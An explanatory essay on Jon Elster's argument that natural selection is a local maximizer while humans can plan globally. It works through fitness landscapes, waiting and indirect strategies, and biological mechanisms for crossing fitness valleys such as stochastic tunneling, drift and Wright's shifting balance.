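# Jon Elster on local and global maximization in evolution and human choice

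## Natural selection as a machine that accepts only immediate gains

Jon Elster argued in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979, revised 1984) that natural selection maximizes only locally, and that the capacity for global maximization is specifically human. A local maximizer accepts any small change that brings an immediate improvement, and stops when no such change is left. A global maximizer compares whole courses of action, so it can turn down a gain, or accept a loss, for the sake of something better later.

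Elster is a Norwegian philosopher and political theorist, born in 1940, who wrote his doctorate on Marx in Paris and later taught in Oslo, Chicago and New York. In much of his work, he applies rational choice theory, which explains actions as the best means to an agent's ends given the agent's beliefs, and looks for where it fails. He is a methodological individualist, meaning that he wants to explain social events ultimately in terms of what individual people think and do.

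### What the chapter was for

The argument comes from the book's first chapter, "Perfect rationality: beyond gradient-climbing", which Elster calls "largely polemical and critical". In it he attacks the borrowing of explanations between biology and the social sciences. Some biologists wrote as though intentions lay behind the forms of organisms, and some sociologists explained institutions by their useful effects, as though something like natural selection kept the useful ones in place. He accepts joint research, and biological analogies as a source of hypotheses, so long as scholars judge the hypotheses by their results. As a warning, he cites the nineteenth-century dispute over whether the individual or the family is the "cell" of society, when nothing guaranteed that society had a counterpart to the cell.

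*Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) sets out the three modes of explanation behind the polemic. Causal explanation, the rule in physics, cites a mechanism and what triggered it. Functional explanation, common in biology, accounts for a feature by its benefits, as when we say an animal has thick fur because fur keeps it warm. Intentional explanation, usual in social science, cites an agent's beliefs and desires. All three must ultimately rest on causes, which is a problem for functional explanation because a feature's benefits come after the feature. Natural selection solves this problem in biology, because ancestors with thicker fur left more young, which inherited the fur. Elster saw no comparably general mechanism for institutions.

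Mongin thinks Elster could have been blunter. Once a sociologist has shown how an institution's benefits feed back to maintain it, that causal account explains why the institution persists, and the word "function" adds nothing. One could say the same of fur, but a biologist need not reconstruct the causal account for every feature, since natural selection is a general mechanism that applies to all of them. The disciplines therefore differ mostly in their burden of proof, because a sociologist has to show the feedback for each institution.

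Elster uses Kant's term "regulative idea" for a working presumption that holds until evidence in the particular case defeats it. Biologists may presume that a feature has a function, by which he means that small variations in it would reduce the organism's reproductive capacity, but they may not presume the same of large variations. With people, the presumption is that they find the best option, and a failure to do so needs a special explanation. Because these are only presumptions, exceptions to either do not refute him. Elster thinks natural selection produced the human capacity for global maximization, but he would use selection to explain only the capacity itself and explain particular choices by that capacity.

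### Fitness, maxima and climbing

Fitness means an organism's expected reproductive success relative to others in its population. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), Elster uses a small calculation to show how differences in fitness can lead to well-adapted behavior that nobody chose. In a population of 100, ten organisms forage efficiently and leave ten surviving offspring each, while the other ninety leave five each. If offspring inherit their parents' way of foraging, the next generation has 100 efficient foragers out of 550, or 18 percent instead of 10. The ratio of efficient to inefficient foragers doubles every generation, rising from 1:9 to more than 100:1 in ten generations.

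Reproductive fitness is different from ecological fitness, Elster's term for living long or comfortably. An animal built only for a long life would make no sacrifices for its young and would do best not to have any. Selection favors a sacrifice of intermediate size, because too little wastes what the parent has already put into an offspring and too much reduces the chance of having more. The old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology is correct for reproductive fitness, but for ecological fitness the phrase is an empirical claim, and often a false one.

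Biologists have pictured fitness as height on a landscape since the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed the image in 1932. Each point is a possible genotype, and neighboring points differ by one mutation. A local maximum is better than every state one small step away. The global maximum is the best state of all, however many steps away it is. Gradient climbing, or hill climbing, means moving only to a nearby state that is immediately better, and stopping when there is none. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) call the formal version an "adaptive walk" in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*. In a greedy walk, the population always moves to its fittest neighbor; in a random one, it moves to any fitter neighbor, chosen by chance. Elster's climber takes a random adaptive walk, because it accepts improvements in whatever order they turn up.

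### How the machine works

Elster treats the organisms in a population as a machine that takes in mutations and says Yes or No to each one, where Yes means that the mutation spreads.

Mutations, the machine's inputs, are random in the sense that, on Elster's account, nothing can make them more likely because they would be useful. They do not all occur equally often. X-rays raise the rate of mutation in general, and nitrous acid raises the rate of one chemical type, the change from cytosine to thymine. Elster compares mutations with misprints. Breaking the typesetter's glasses will produce more errors in the second edition of a book, but there is no way to produce more of just those errors that happen to correct factual mistakes in the first.

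Melamed, Shemer and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption in *De novo rates of a Trypanosoma-resistant mutation in two human populations*. They report that a mutation protecting against African sleeping sickness arises anew significantly more often in Africans than in Europeans, and so in the population where it helps. The group had earlier reported the same pattern for the sickle-cell mutation, which protects carriers of a single copy against malaria. The evolutionary geneticist Brian Charlesworth (2022) objected to the statistics of that earlier study in *Brian Charlesworth on the errors of a new paper*. The study found nine new sickle-cell mutations in the sperm of seven African men and none in that of four European men, but five of the nine came from one man and two each from two others. A single mutation in a precursor cell can end up in many sperm, so the proper count is three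 men out of seven against none out of four. Charlesworth put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about 11 percent. Direct counting gives an even weaker result, because if three of the eleven men carry the mutation, all three will be among the seven Africans in 35 of 165 possible cases, or 21 percent.

The objection does not settle whether the newer finding is right, since that finding concerns another gene. But Elster's argument does not depend heavily on the answer. If a mutation that already helps arose more often, the population would adapt faster, and selection would still accept the mutation only if it brought an immediate gain.

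That test is whether the first organism to carry the mutation reproduces better than its rivals. If it does, Elster assumes, its descendants multiply until the whole population has the new variant. In real populations, most good mutations disappear while they are still rare. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* (Das, Direito and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard approximation in which a mutant with a proportional growth advantage *s* takes over a large population with probability 1 − e^(−2*s*), and a mutant with no advantage never does. An advantage of 1 percent therefore gives a new mutant only a 2 percent chance, so the same mutation may have to occur some fifty times before it spreads. These chance losses don't change the local maxima, but they make it less certain which one a population will reach.

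Every accepted mutation also changes the organism in which the next one is tested. A mutation can be beneficial on one genetic background and harmful on another, which geneticists call sign epistasis. Srivastava and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2006, on an enzyme that makes *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic. Five mutations together turn a poor version of the enzyme into a very effective one, and they can occur in 120 orders. The experimenters built all the intermediate forms and found that resistance rose at every step in only 18 of those orders.

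The machine stops when it would reject every possible input, and the population is then at a local maximum. Elster writes "if the machine ever arrives" there, and the condition matters because the climb can be extremely long. Kaznatcheev (2013) proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that on some unchanging landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. On some landscapes with a single peak, a typical climb takes an enormous number of steps even though every point has a short uphill route to the peak. Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real organisms from them. Still, these landscapes show that a population can fail to reach the highest peak because the climb takes too long, as well as by getting stuck on a lower one.

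### Why the order of mutations matters

Several local maxima may be reachable from the same starting point, and chance then determines which one the population reaches. Elster's later book illustrates this with a simple diagram. From state A, one mutation leads to B and another leads to C. Both are improvements on A, and C is better than B, but no single mutation leads from B to C. If the mutation to B occurs first and spreads, the population stays at B. A planner who knew about C could refuse B and wait, but natural selection has no mechanism for passing up an immediate improvement to wait for a better one.

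The formula for a mutant's chance of spreading shows how often this would happen. Suppose that B is 5 percent fitter than A, that C is 10 percent fitter than A, and that the two mutations are rare and equally frequent. A B mutant then has about a 10 percent chance of taking over, and a C mutant about 18 percent. Roughly two populations in three would end at C, and the rest would remain at B. If the mutation to B occurred ten times as often as the mutation to C, five populations in six would end at B, the lower peak.

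Mutation rates do differ in this way. *Transient mutation bias increases the predictability of evolution on an empirical genotype–phenotype landscape* reports work on bacteria that had lost the ability to swim. Mutations in several genes could restore it, and the bacteria's mutation bias favored a route through one of them, *ntrB*. Such a bias can leave a population on an inferior peak or steer it towards a superior one, but the height of the distant peak does not influence the first step in either case.

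### What the model leaves out

Elster says that the model is highly simplified and that he kept to first principles to avoid mistakes about biology. The simplification he calls crucial is that all mutations are small, typically the replacement of one letter in the genetic code. He knew that larger ones occur, for instance when an organism acquires an extra copy of a gene, but thought them minor compared with leaps in human design such as the switch from the horse-drawn carriage to the automobile. He acknowledges that some historians of technology see invention, too, as a long accumulation of small improvements, but maintains that it still differs enough from natural selection for his purposes.

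Small steps matter because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. Elster compares natural selection to the game of turning one word into another by changing one letter at a time, where every step must produce a real word. HAIR becomes DEAN in four moves, through HEIR, HEAR and DEAR. He doubts that any number of moves would turn HAIR into LYNX.

The other simplifications concern how variants arise and spread. Elster assumes asexual reproduction, so mutation is the only source of new variants and he can ignore the reshuffling of genes between parents. He leaves out genetic drift, the change in a variant's frequency through luck in who happens to reproduce. He also leaves out frequency-dependent selection, where the value of a variant depends on how common it already is, and other processes that keep two variants in a population indefinitely. The sickle-cell mutation persists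 through one of these other processes. As Charlesworth explains, people with one copy are protected against malaria and people with two have a near-lethal disease, so in malarial regions the variant neither takes over nor dies out. Elster's machine can't represent this outcome because it can only accept or reject a mutation.

These are large omissions, and some of the omitted processes can move a population off a local peak. In 2007 Elster conceded that the picture was simplistic but said that a fuller one would "modify" his claim without overturning it.

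### Changing environments and fine adaptation

The last assumption is that the environment stays constant. A mutation is good or bad only for a given organism in given surroundings, so when the surroundings change, the landscape changes too. Das and colleagues show this in their model of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. The landscape has one peak at very low and very high doses, and the population is certain to reach it. At doses in between, the landscape has many peaks, and the population may not reach the highest.

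Elster distinguishes two kinds of change. Some comes from outside the organisms, such as a shift in climate. If it never stops, the population never comes to rest, and if it is fast enough, the population may not even reach the current local maximum. Other change comes from the evolution of the organisms themselves, as when predators become faster and their prey harder to catch. In this case one can at least ask whether all the species could reach local maxima relative to one another, and Elster thought his conclusions would extend to it without much trouble.

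Environmental change can also help, because a structure always has properties besides those that selection favored it for, and one of these may become useful in new conditions. Biologists call this preadaptation. Elster accepts that it can bring a population to a global maximum it could not reach while conditions stayed the same, but he regards such cases as accidents, since no general mechanism produces them.

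Most organisms could thus be badly adapted most of the time if their environment changed much faster than useful mutations appeared. Elster believes, based on observation, that our world is different. In many well-documented cases, an animal's structure or behavior is strikingly close to what an engineer or economist would have recommended for the same problem. Elster later inferred from this fine adaptation that organisms adjust much faster than their environments change, though they always lag somewhat behind.

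Natural selection often matches the engineer despite being confined to local maxima, because a local maximum can also be the global one. Srivastava and colleagues note that if the effects of mutations simply add up, the landscape has only one peak and every useful mutation leads towards it, in whatever order the mutations arrive. Foresight would not lead to a better final form on such a landscape.

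## What a planner can do that a climber cannot

Foresight can help in two ways on a landscape with several peaks, and Elster defines both as things natural selection cannot do. An agent can wait, refusing an improvement now so that it can take a larger one later. It can also use an indirect strategy, accepting a loss now to make a larger gain possible later. Elster calls this *reculer pour mieux sauter*, roughly "one step backward, two steps forward".

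### Elster's examples

*Myopia and Foresight*, a chapter of *Explaining Social Behavior*, starts with an earthworm that moves to a nearby spot if the soil there is damper, and a firm that looks at routines close to its present ones and adopts one that promises better short-run results. Elster describes both climbers as short-sighted in space as well as in time. Elster thinks people can do better because they can represent absent things to themselves, including the later results of a present choice.

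Elster's main example of an indirect strategy is investment, in which people consume less now so that they can consume more later. He says this makes sense only if the agent can survive the worse state and the later gain is large enough to justify the loss. Someone who catches fish by hand would catch many more with a net, but catches nothing while making it. If a few days without fish would mean starvation, they can't stop to make a net, however good it would be. Making one is also a mistake if the fish are about to leave the stream, because the net won't catch enough to make up for the days without fish.

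Elster points out that "investment" has a different meaning when biologists speak of "parental investment". An investor consumes less now to consume more later, whereas a parent gives up some of its own chances of a long life to have more surviving offspring. The mutation behind the parent's sacrifice raises reproductive success from the start, so selection can favor it without any step back, and it is not an indirect strategy.

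Elster illustrates a true step back with a harder version of his word game, in which every change of a letter must leave a meaningful sentence. The player must turn "I tend my looks" into "I send my books". Elster goes through "I send my looks", which breaks the rule. The corresponding organism would carry a defective protein and might leave no descendants to take the next step. But a player who changes the other letter first gets "I tend my books", which is meaningful. One bad intermediate form therefore does not establish a fitness valley, because another route may avoid it. Elster allows for this when he says that the final form is out of reach if *all* the feasible routes require a step back.

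Elster uses wine and marriage as examples of waiting. Many wines are good when bottled but better years later, so a drinker who wants the better wine has to leave a good one unopened. A person may turn down an acceptable spouse in the hope of meeting someone better suited, at the risk that nobody better comes along.

The 2007 chapter adds a third ability, aiming ahead of a moving target. A hunter who always runs towards an animal's present position follows a curved path and may never catch it, but one who runs straight to where the animal will be can catch it even if he is somewhat slower. Elster extends the comparison to species. A fox may be able to cut off a hare, but foxes as a species cannot evolve to suit the hares of a few thousand years from now. People who foresee a change in the climate can prepare for it or try to prevent it.

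In Elster's last example, a rescuer on a beach sees someone drowning farther along the shore. She runs faster than she swims, so the straight line is not the quickest route. Suppose she stands 20 meters from the water, the swimmer is 20 meters out, and the distance along the shore is 60 meters. If she runs at 6 meters per second and swims at 1, the straight line takes about 42 seconds. Running to the point on the shore opposite the swimmer and then swimming out takes about 31. She gets closer to the swimmer the whole way, so this is not strictly a step back, but she does not start in the direction that would bring her closer fastest. A climber that accepts any improvement could take the same route, but only by luck, because its rule does not favor that route over others that also bring it closer.

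### Six designs in a row

A numerical example shows how far ahead an agent must look for a step back to be worthwhile. Six designs in a row yield 2, 4, 3, 1, 6 and 9 per period. The agent may move one place per period and receives the yield of the design it moves to. A climber that starts at the design yielding 2 moves to the one yielding 4 and stops, because both neighbors yield less. The table compares staying there with moving toward the best design.

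| Period | Pay if it stays | Pay if it leaves | Total if it stays | Total if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 28 |

Leaving is worse than staying over one, two or three periods and better over four or more. A planner that adds up its payoffs over three periods therefore stays, and one that adds them up over four leaves. Both compare whole sequences of steps, but the three-period planner ends up in the same place as the climber.

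The three-period planner's mistake, if it is one, comes from ignoring everything after its horizon. By the third period it would have reached a design with a payoff of 6, better than its current one. If it also counted two further periods at that payoff, leaving would total 22 and staying 20, so it would leave even without knowing about the design with a payoff of 9. An agent can thus make up for a short horizon by counting the future value of the position it expects to reach.

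Whether staying is a mistake depends on how long the agent has left. With only three periods to live, it does best to stay. A rational agent may therefore never reach the global maximum, because the best plan does not always lead to the best state. Elster's condition about survival also matters. If the agent needs at least 2 per period to stay alive, the design yielding 1 is fatal, and looking further ahead will not help. The agent might still cross if it could first save some of the 4 it gets now, but saving also takes planning.

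The example also depends on the rule that the agent moves one place per period. An agent that could jump four places would go straight from 4 to 9 and would need no patience. Elster says global maximization allows such jumps because it permits steps of any size, and he quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that no number of added mail coaches will produce a railway. People can make large jumps partly because a design on paper, unlike every intermediate form in evolution, does not have to be viable.

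There is no reason to wait in this row, because the design that yields 4 lies on the way to the one that yields 9. Waiting matters when taking one option rules out another. Suppose an agent gets 2 per period and can switch permanently now to something that yields 4. From the third period on, something that yields 7 will be available, but only to an agent that has not switched. Over three periods, switching now yields 12 and waiting yields 11. Over four periods, waiting yields 18 and switching now yields 16. A climber takes the 4 immediately and so loses access to the 7.

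If the better option may never appear, as with Elster's choice of a spouse, the agent also has to consider how likely it is. If a disappointed agent can still take the 4 in the third period, then over four periods waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of the better option is above two in three. Over ten periods, a chance of one in six is enough. If the first offer lapses in the meantime, the required chance over four periods rises to four in five. A planner can therefore have good reason to do what the climber does.

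### A claim about what we may presume

Elster denies only that biologists may presume that biological adaptation will leave a local maximum and reach a global one. He can accept that it sometimes does. In the 2007 book, he says that natural selection has no mechanism that can imitate, "in a systematic way", the human ability to wait, use indirect strategies or act in advance.

Learning by reward can imitate rational choice, but not systematically. The 2007 book reports experiments in which an animal can press two levers. One gives a reward after a varying number of presses. The other makes a new reward available after a varying time, however often the animal presses it. The best policy is to press the first lever most of the time and check the second occasionally. Animals press the second far more often, because they equalize the average return from the two levers instead of the return from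 one more press. With other combinations of rewards, the same learning process sometimes produces the choices a rational agent would make, so an observer who saw only those cases might conclude that the animal was calculating.

Kant contrasted regulative ideas with constitutive principles, such as "Everything has a cause", which allow no exceptions. He treated the old doctrine that living forms make up a continuous series as a regulative idea, advice to look for an intermediate between any two forms rather than an assertion about nature.

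Elster wants biologists to treat "everything has a function" in the same way. He criticizes the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr for writing that a "functionless site" is one whose function nobody has yet determined, because no evidence could count against that view. He prefers Curio's advice to assume that a trait has survival value until someone shows otherwise. This presumption covers only small variations, so a biologist who claims that an organism is better than every distantly related design has to show how it evolved to be better.

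Elster mentions that an organism may acquire a spare copy of a gene, which mutates into a useless form and later into a superior one. He calls this improvement a possible consequence of gene duplication but insists that it is not the function of duplication, since the gene was not copied for the sake of the later improvement.

Mongin reads the chapter as an original discussion of the burden of proof in science. On his reading, specialists normally accept an explanation of their discipline's usual kind if it looks compatible with a mechanism they already know, but they have to spell out the mechanism for any other kind, as biologists must when they apply game theory to animal behavior. He suggests this could add to the philosopher Carl Hempel's idea of "explanation sketches", outlines of explanations with details still to fill in. He also thinks it could explain what Thomas Kuhn called normal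 science, the routine work done within an accepted framework, without appealing to the sociology of scientists.

A general mechanism that regularly took populations across fitness valleys would count against Elster's thesis. So would evidence that people miss the better option so often that their failures need no special explanation. Single exceptions would not refute the thesis, because it is a presumption.

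The presumption about human planning seems less secure than the one about natural selection, however, because selection operates whenever organisms differ in heritable ways that affect reproduction, whereas people do not always plan. Elster writes in 2007 that having the capacity for long-term planning "does not imply that it will be used", because people must also care enough about the future to act on what they foresee. The capacity justifies presuming that people can find a better option several steps away. The 1979 chapter presumes that they usually do, which requires further evidence about how far ahead they look and how impatient they are.

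A presumption of this kind may also be kept too easily. Mongin raises this problem for a method Elster shares in part with Max Weber, who first tried to explain an action as fully rational and turned to other explanations only if that failed. Mongin objects that in practice the rational model usually appears to fit, so nobody has a reason to look for another. The six designs show how this could happen. An observer who sees an agent stay at 4 can call it a climber, a planner with a short horizon, or a planner who knows that it has three periods left. To tell these apart, the observer would have to vary the time available or the width of the valley and see whether the agent's choice changes.

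### From local selection to the capacity to plan

Elster calls himself a reductionist because he traces planning back to natural selection, but he does so in two steps. He first explains a particular choice, say a farmer's decision to save seed for next year, as an exercise of a general capacity for solving problems rationally. He then uses natural selection to explain why people have that capacity. Elster compares this with the work of Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who hold that the capacity for culture has a very different biological basis from cultural behavior. He rejects the more direct approach of C. D. Darlington and R. D. Masters, who tend to look for the biology behind specific patterns of behavior.

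A process without foresight can produce foresight, because a product can have abilities that the process behind it lacks. Elster's example is again the predator that intercepts its prey. Selection could favor each improvement in the predator's aim because the predator caught more food that season.

The same must hold for planning, and this puts a condition on Elster's account. If selection climbs only by small steps, each small increase in foresight has to bring a net benefit when it appears. This fails in the row of six designs, where an agent that looks two or three periods ahead does no better than one that looks one period ahead, and does worse if foresight has any disadvantage, such as requiring a larger brain. Selection would then never reach the four-period planner, because it would first have to pass through these less successful agents.

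The outcome changes if organisms also face easier problems. If three successive designs yield 4, 3 and 9 per period, leaving the first yields 12 over two periods (3 + 9), against 8 for staying, so looking just two periods ahead already helps. With a range of problems, some with narrow valleys and some with wider ones, each small increase in foresight could be useful. Elster's account is therefore consistent as long as our ancestors faced such a range, or acquired part of the capacity for foresight as a by-product of something else that was useful.

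In 2007 Elster reports limited foresight in other animals, which fits this gradual picture. He distinguishes planning to satisfy a present need better from planning for a need one does not yet have. An alcoholic who passes up a drink in a nearby restaurant to buy a whole bottle for the same price at a distant shop is planning for a present need, while someone who saves for old age is planning for a future one. Elster says that animals plan for present needs, and that recent evidence suggests primates may be able to plan for future ones. This weakens the 1979 claim that the capacity is specifically human, but the contrast between planning and natural selection does not depend on which species can plan.

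Anyone who accepts the two steps must also explain why biology should account for the capacity to plan but not for how people use it. Mongin remarks that natural selection maximizes one thing, reproductive success, while people have no equivalent natural goal, if only because they can maximize at different levels. They can look for the best choice, for instance, or for the best way of making choices. A general capacity to plan can therefore serve almost any goal, including goals that reduce fitness. The same foresight lets one couple save for a large family and another avoid having children, and the origin of the capacity does not explain the difference.

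Elster's later work nevertheless gives biology a more direct role in some behavior. He thinks that natural selection most plausibly shaped emotions, which come with tendencies to act in certain ways. Selection should have made men more prone to sexual jealousy than women, he argues, because a man can never be certain that he is the father. He cites killings of spouses in Canada between 1974 and 1983. Men committed 812, of which 195 (24 percent) were out of jealousy, and women committed 248, of which 19 (8 percent) were. The difference fits his prediction, but it could also reflect what men learn about honor and possession. If Elster is right, natural selection helps explain these acts through an emotion rather than through a general capacity to plan. The two-step reduction still applies to a choice insofar as it results from planning, but many choices also involve emotions.

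## How evolution can cross a valley without foresight

In Elster's machine, a population is uniform because each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears. Real populations always include some harmful mutants, because selection takes time to remove them. While a harmful mutation lasts, one of its carriers may have an offspring with a second mutation that more than makes up for the first. That offspring's descendants can then take over, which moves the population across a fitness valley without foresight.

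### The crossing rate in a large population

Suppose *N* asexual organisms are at a local maximum. A first mutation occurs at rate *u* per birth and lowers fitness by a fraction *s*. Its carriers acquire a second mutation at rate *v*, and the double mutant is fitter than the original form. In each generation, mutation turns a fraction *u* of the population into new carriers, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the existing ones. The two processes balance when carriers make up *u*/*s* of the population. The *Nu*/*s* carriers then produce *Nuv*/*s* double mutants per generation. If each double mutant has a chance *p* of spreading, successful ones arise at rate *Nuvp*/*s*, and the expected wait is *s*/(*Nuvp*) generations.

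As an example, both mutation rates could be one in a million, with the first mutation's disadvantage *s* at 1 percent and the double mutant's chance of spreading *p* at 0.1. A population of a million would then have about 100 carriers of the first mutation at any time. On average, they would produce a double mutant every 10,000 generations, and a double mutant would succeed in spreading once every 100,000 generations. In a population of 100 million, the wait for a successful one would be only 1,000 generations. For a bacterium that divides once an hour, 100,000 generations take about eleven years and 1,000 take about six weeks.

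Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) give a fuller theory in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* and check it against computer simulations. The table applies their equations to the same figures.

| Population | Wait by the simple formula (generations) | Wait by the fuller theory (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 billion | 1.8 million |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
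| 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 170 |

The simple formula works for populations of about 700 to a few hundred million organisms. In larger populations it is too optimistic, because the carriers need about 100 generations to build up to their usual number. In smaller ones, the whole population can drift into the valley, a possibility the formula leaves out.

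The wait also depends on how much the first mutation reduces fitness. If the reduction were well below 0.06 percent, selection would hardly affect the carriers before a successful double mutant appeared, and a population of a million would wait only a few thousand generations. If the first mutation were lethal, like the defective protein in Elster's comparison with word games, both mutations would have to occur in the same birth, and the wait would be about 10 million generations.

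Geneticists call this kind of crossing stochastic tunneling. In the example, a harmful lineage rarely grows beyond about 100 members, so nearly all of the population stays on the old peak until the double mutant spreads. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) contrasts tunneling with crossing by fixation, in which the harmful mutation first spreads through the whole population. In tunneling, the double mutant competes with the original form and so has to be fitter than it. After fixation, the original form is gone, and the next mutant only has to be fitter than the harmful form that replaced it.

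The few organisms that cross the valley are not making an investment in Elster's sense. A new harmful mutant has a *vp*/*s* chance of leaving successful double-mutant descendants, or one in 100,000 here. The other 99,999 lineages suffer the mutation's harm and die out.

In 2007, Elster allowed for such crossings, noting that competition does not eliminate inferior forms instantly, so some may survive long enough to produce a better one. He wrote that this depends on "the relative speed of two processes": the extinction of inferior varieties and the arrival of favorable mutations. The ratio *vp*/*s* expresses this comparison exactly, where *vp* is the rate at which a carrier produces successful double mutants and *s* is the rate at which selection removes carriers.

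The ratio also explains why wide valleys are much harder to cross. If the route has two harmful intermediate forms instead of one, each 1 percent less fit than the original, the rate of crossing falls by another factor of 10,000. A population of a million would wait a billion generations to cross, and a population of 100 million would wait 10 million generations. A planner who can survive the extra step loses only one more period. Weissman and colleagues found that large populations can cross wide valleys quickly if the intermediates are nearly neutral, but they stress that biologists know very little about which landscapes are typical in nature.

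Elster's reply also applies to waiting. In his diagram of A, B and C, the lesser improvement B is a trap only if it takes over before a successful C mutant appears. Suppose again that B is 5 percent and C 10 percent fitter than A, and that each mutation occurs once in a million births. In a population of a thousand, a successful B mutant's descendants need about 80 generations to become half of the population, and the chance of a successful C mutant in that time is between 1 and 2 percent. In a population of a million, they need about 220 generations, which is long enough for about forty successful C mutants to appear. C will almost always win in the larger population, even though selection favors B over A throughout.

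### Drift and Wright's shifting balance

In a small population, drift can spread a harmful mutation to every member, so the whole population does step back in fitness. In the example, populations below about 700 organisms usually cross the valley this way. Crossing takes longest near that size, on the order of 100 million generations, because drift is already weak and harmful mutants are still few. Ochs and Desai (2015) found a similar pattern in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, where a population could either take an immediate gain or cross a valley to something better. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the immediate gain.

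Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape, built a theory of evolution on drift in small populations. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) set out its three phases in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*. In the theory, a species consists of many small local populations. First, drift takes some of them down into valleys, within reach of new peaks. Selection then moves them up those peaks. Finally, the populations on the highest peaks spread their genes through the rest of the species.

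Dividing a population can greatly speed up crossing. With the figures above, a single population of 10,000 needs about 10 million generations. If it is split into 100 isolated groups of 100, the fastest group should cross in roughly 60,000, and migrants can then carry the new form to the others. In *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Bitbol and Schwab (2014) found that subdivision helps significantly only if the groups are small enough to cross by fixation.

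Shifting balance comes closer than the other objections to the general mechanism that Elster's thesis rules out, but there is little evidence that it is common. Coyne, Barton and Turelli found some support for its separate phases, but few observations that the whole process explained better than ordinary selection in a large population. They concluded that biologists had no good reason to regard it as an important source of adaptations. Drift also takes groups into valleys whether or not there is a higher peak on the other side.

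### Spare genes and changing environments

Elster raised one of the objections himself with his example of the spare gene that becomes useless and later superior. But the step back is small if the original copy keeps working. The organism's only disadvantage, at most, is carrying a useless piece of DNA, so the spare gene crosses something closer to a plateau than a valley, and the wait is correspondingly short.

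In 1979 Elster thought it was far from clear how important such large mutations were in evolution. By 2007 he accepted that some may have allowed developments that small mutations could not have produced. This weakens his assumption that all steps are small, but not his claim about foresight.

A changing environment can temporarily remove a fitness valley or make it shallower. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) analyzes populations in environments that go through a series of phases. A mutant that is unfit on average may still multiply in a phase that favors it. Even if the intermediate forms are unfit in every phase, they may be less unfit in some than in others. Because crossings are rare but quick, the analysis can calculate a crossing rate for each phase and combine these into an effective rate.

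Such variation can speed up the crossing even if the average fitness loss stays the same. Suppose that the first mutation reduces fitness by 0.2 percent in one long phase and by 1.8 percent in another of equal length. The average loss is still 1 percent, but because the crossing rate is proportional to 1/*s*, the population crosses nearly three times as fast as it would under a constant loss of 1 percent, with most crossings happening in the milder phase.

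Elster's answer to preadaptation, that it is "a chance phenomenon only", applies here too, since a climate does not become milder because a better form lies beyond the valley. But if the phases recur regularly, the opportunities to cross do too, which makes them less accidental than the single lucky change he seems to have had in mind.

### Landscapes with many dimensions

The usual picture of a landscape, with two horizontal directions and one for height, may exaggerate how easily a population gets trapped. A genotype has far more neighbors than a point on a map, and a population is trapped only if all of them are less fit. Wright knew this, and Pigliucci and colleagues describe a diagram in his 1932 paper with 32 genetic combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten.

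A stretch of nine DNA letters has 262,144 possible sequences, each with 27 neighbors that differ from it by one letter. If fitness were assigned at random, a sequence would have a one in 28 chance of being fitter than all its neighbors, so there would be about 9,400 local maxima. With ten letters, the chance falls to one in 31, but the number of local maxima rises to about 34,000. Adding letters therefore makes any given sequence less likely to be a local maximum where evolution could get stuck, even though the total number of local maxima grows.

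Fitness in nature is not random, so it has to be measured. For *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, García Pastor and colleagues collected an unusually large set of measurements. They edited the bacterial gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks, and measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions in the presence of the drug. The landscape had 514 peaks, yet many paths that rose at every step led to the highest ones. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* (2023) reports that many genotypes started out on the slopes of the highest peaks. The ecologist James O'Dwyer, who commented on the work, noted that this was not guaranteed.

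*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* covers DNA sites where attached proteins switch genes on or off. The landscapes of these sites had about as many peaks as random landscapes, but populations starting from random sequences still had a fair chance of reaching a high peak. Which peak they reached depended largely on luck.

These results mean that foresight would help less, because a climber often does well without it. They do not show populations leaving local maxima. A bacterium on one of the lower peaks among the 514 still has no uphill step. Each study also covers only a small piece of DNA under particular conditions.

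Population genetics also supports the opposite objection, that Elster credits selection with too much. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that when several genes interact and sexual reproduction reshuffles them, a population can settle at a point that is not even a local maximum. The same can happen when a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. Average fitness may even fall under selection alone. Elster's simplifications exclude these cases from his model. The cases make "local maximizer" a less accurate name for natural selection, but they don't show that it has foresight.

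### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

Researchers can rarely follow every mutation in a living population, but they can in a digital one. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Programs that performed logical operations received extra energy and so copied themselves faster. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree. Performing it multiplied a program's energy by 32.

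EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In five of the 23, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful when it occurred. In each of these five populations, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, and three of the five programs lost the ability. In one population, the harmful mutation had destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals carried it, but one of them produced the mutant that could perform EQU.

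The researchers tested only the last mutation before EQU in each population, so they may have missed earlier steps back that also mattered. But most of the progress did not require steps back. Complex operations evolved from simpler ones, provided selection also favored the simpler ones, which is how Elster's climber would proceed.

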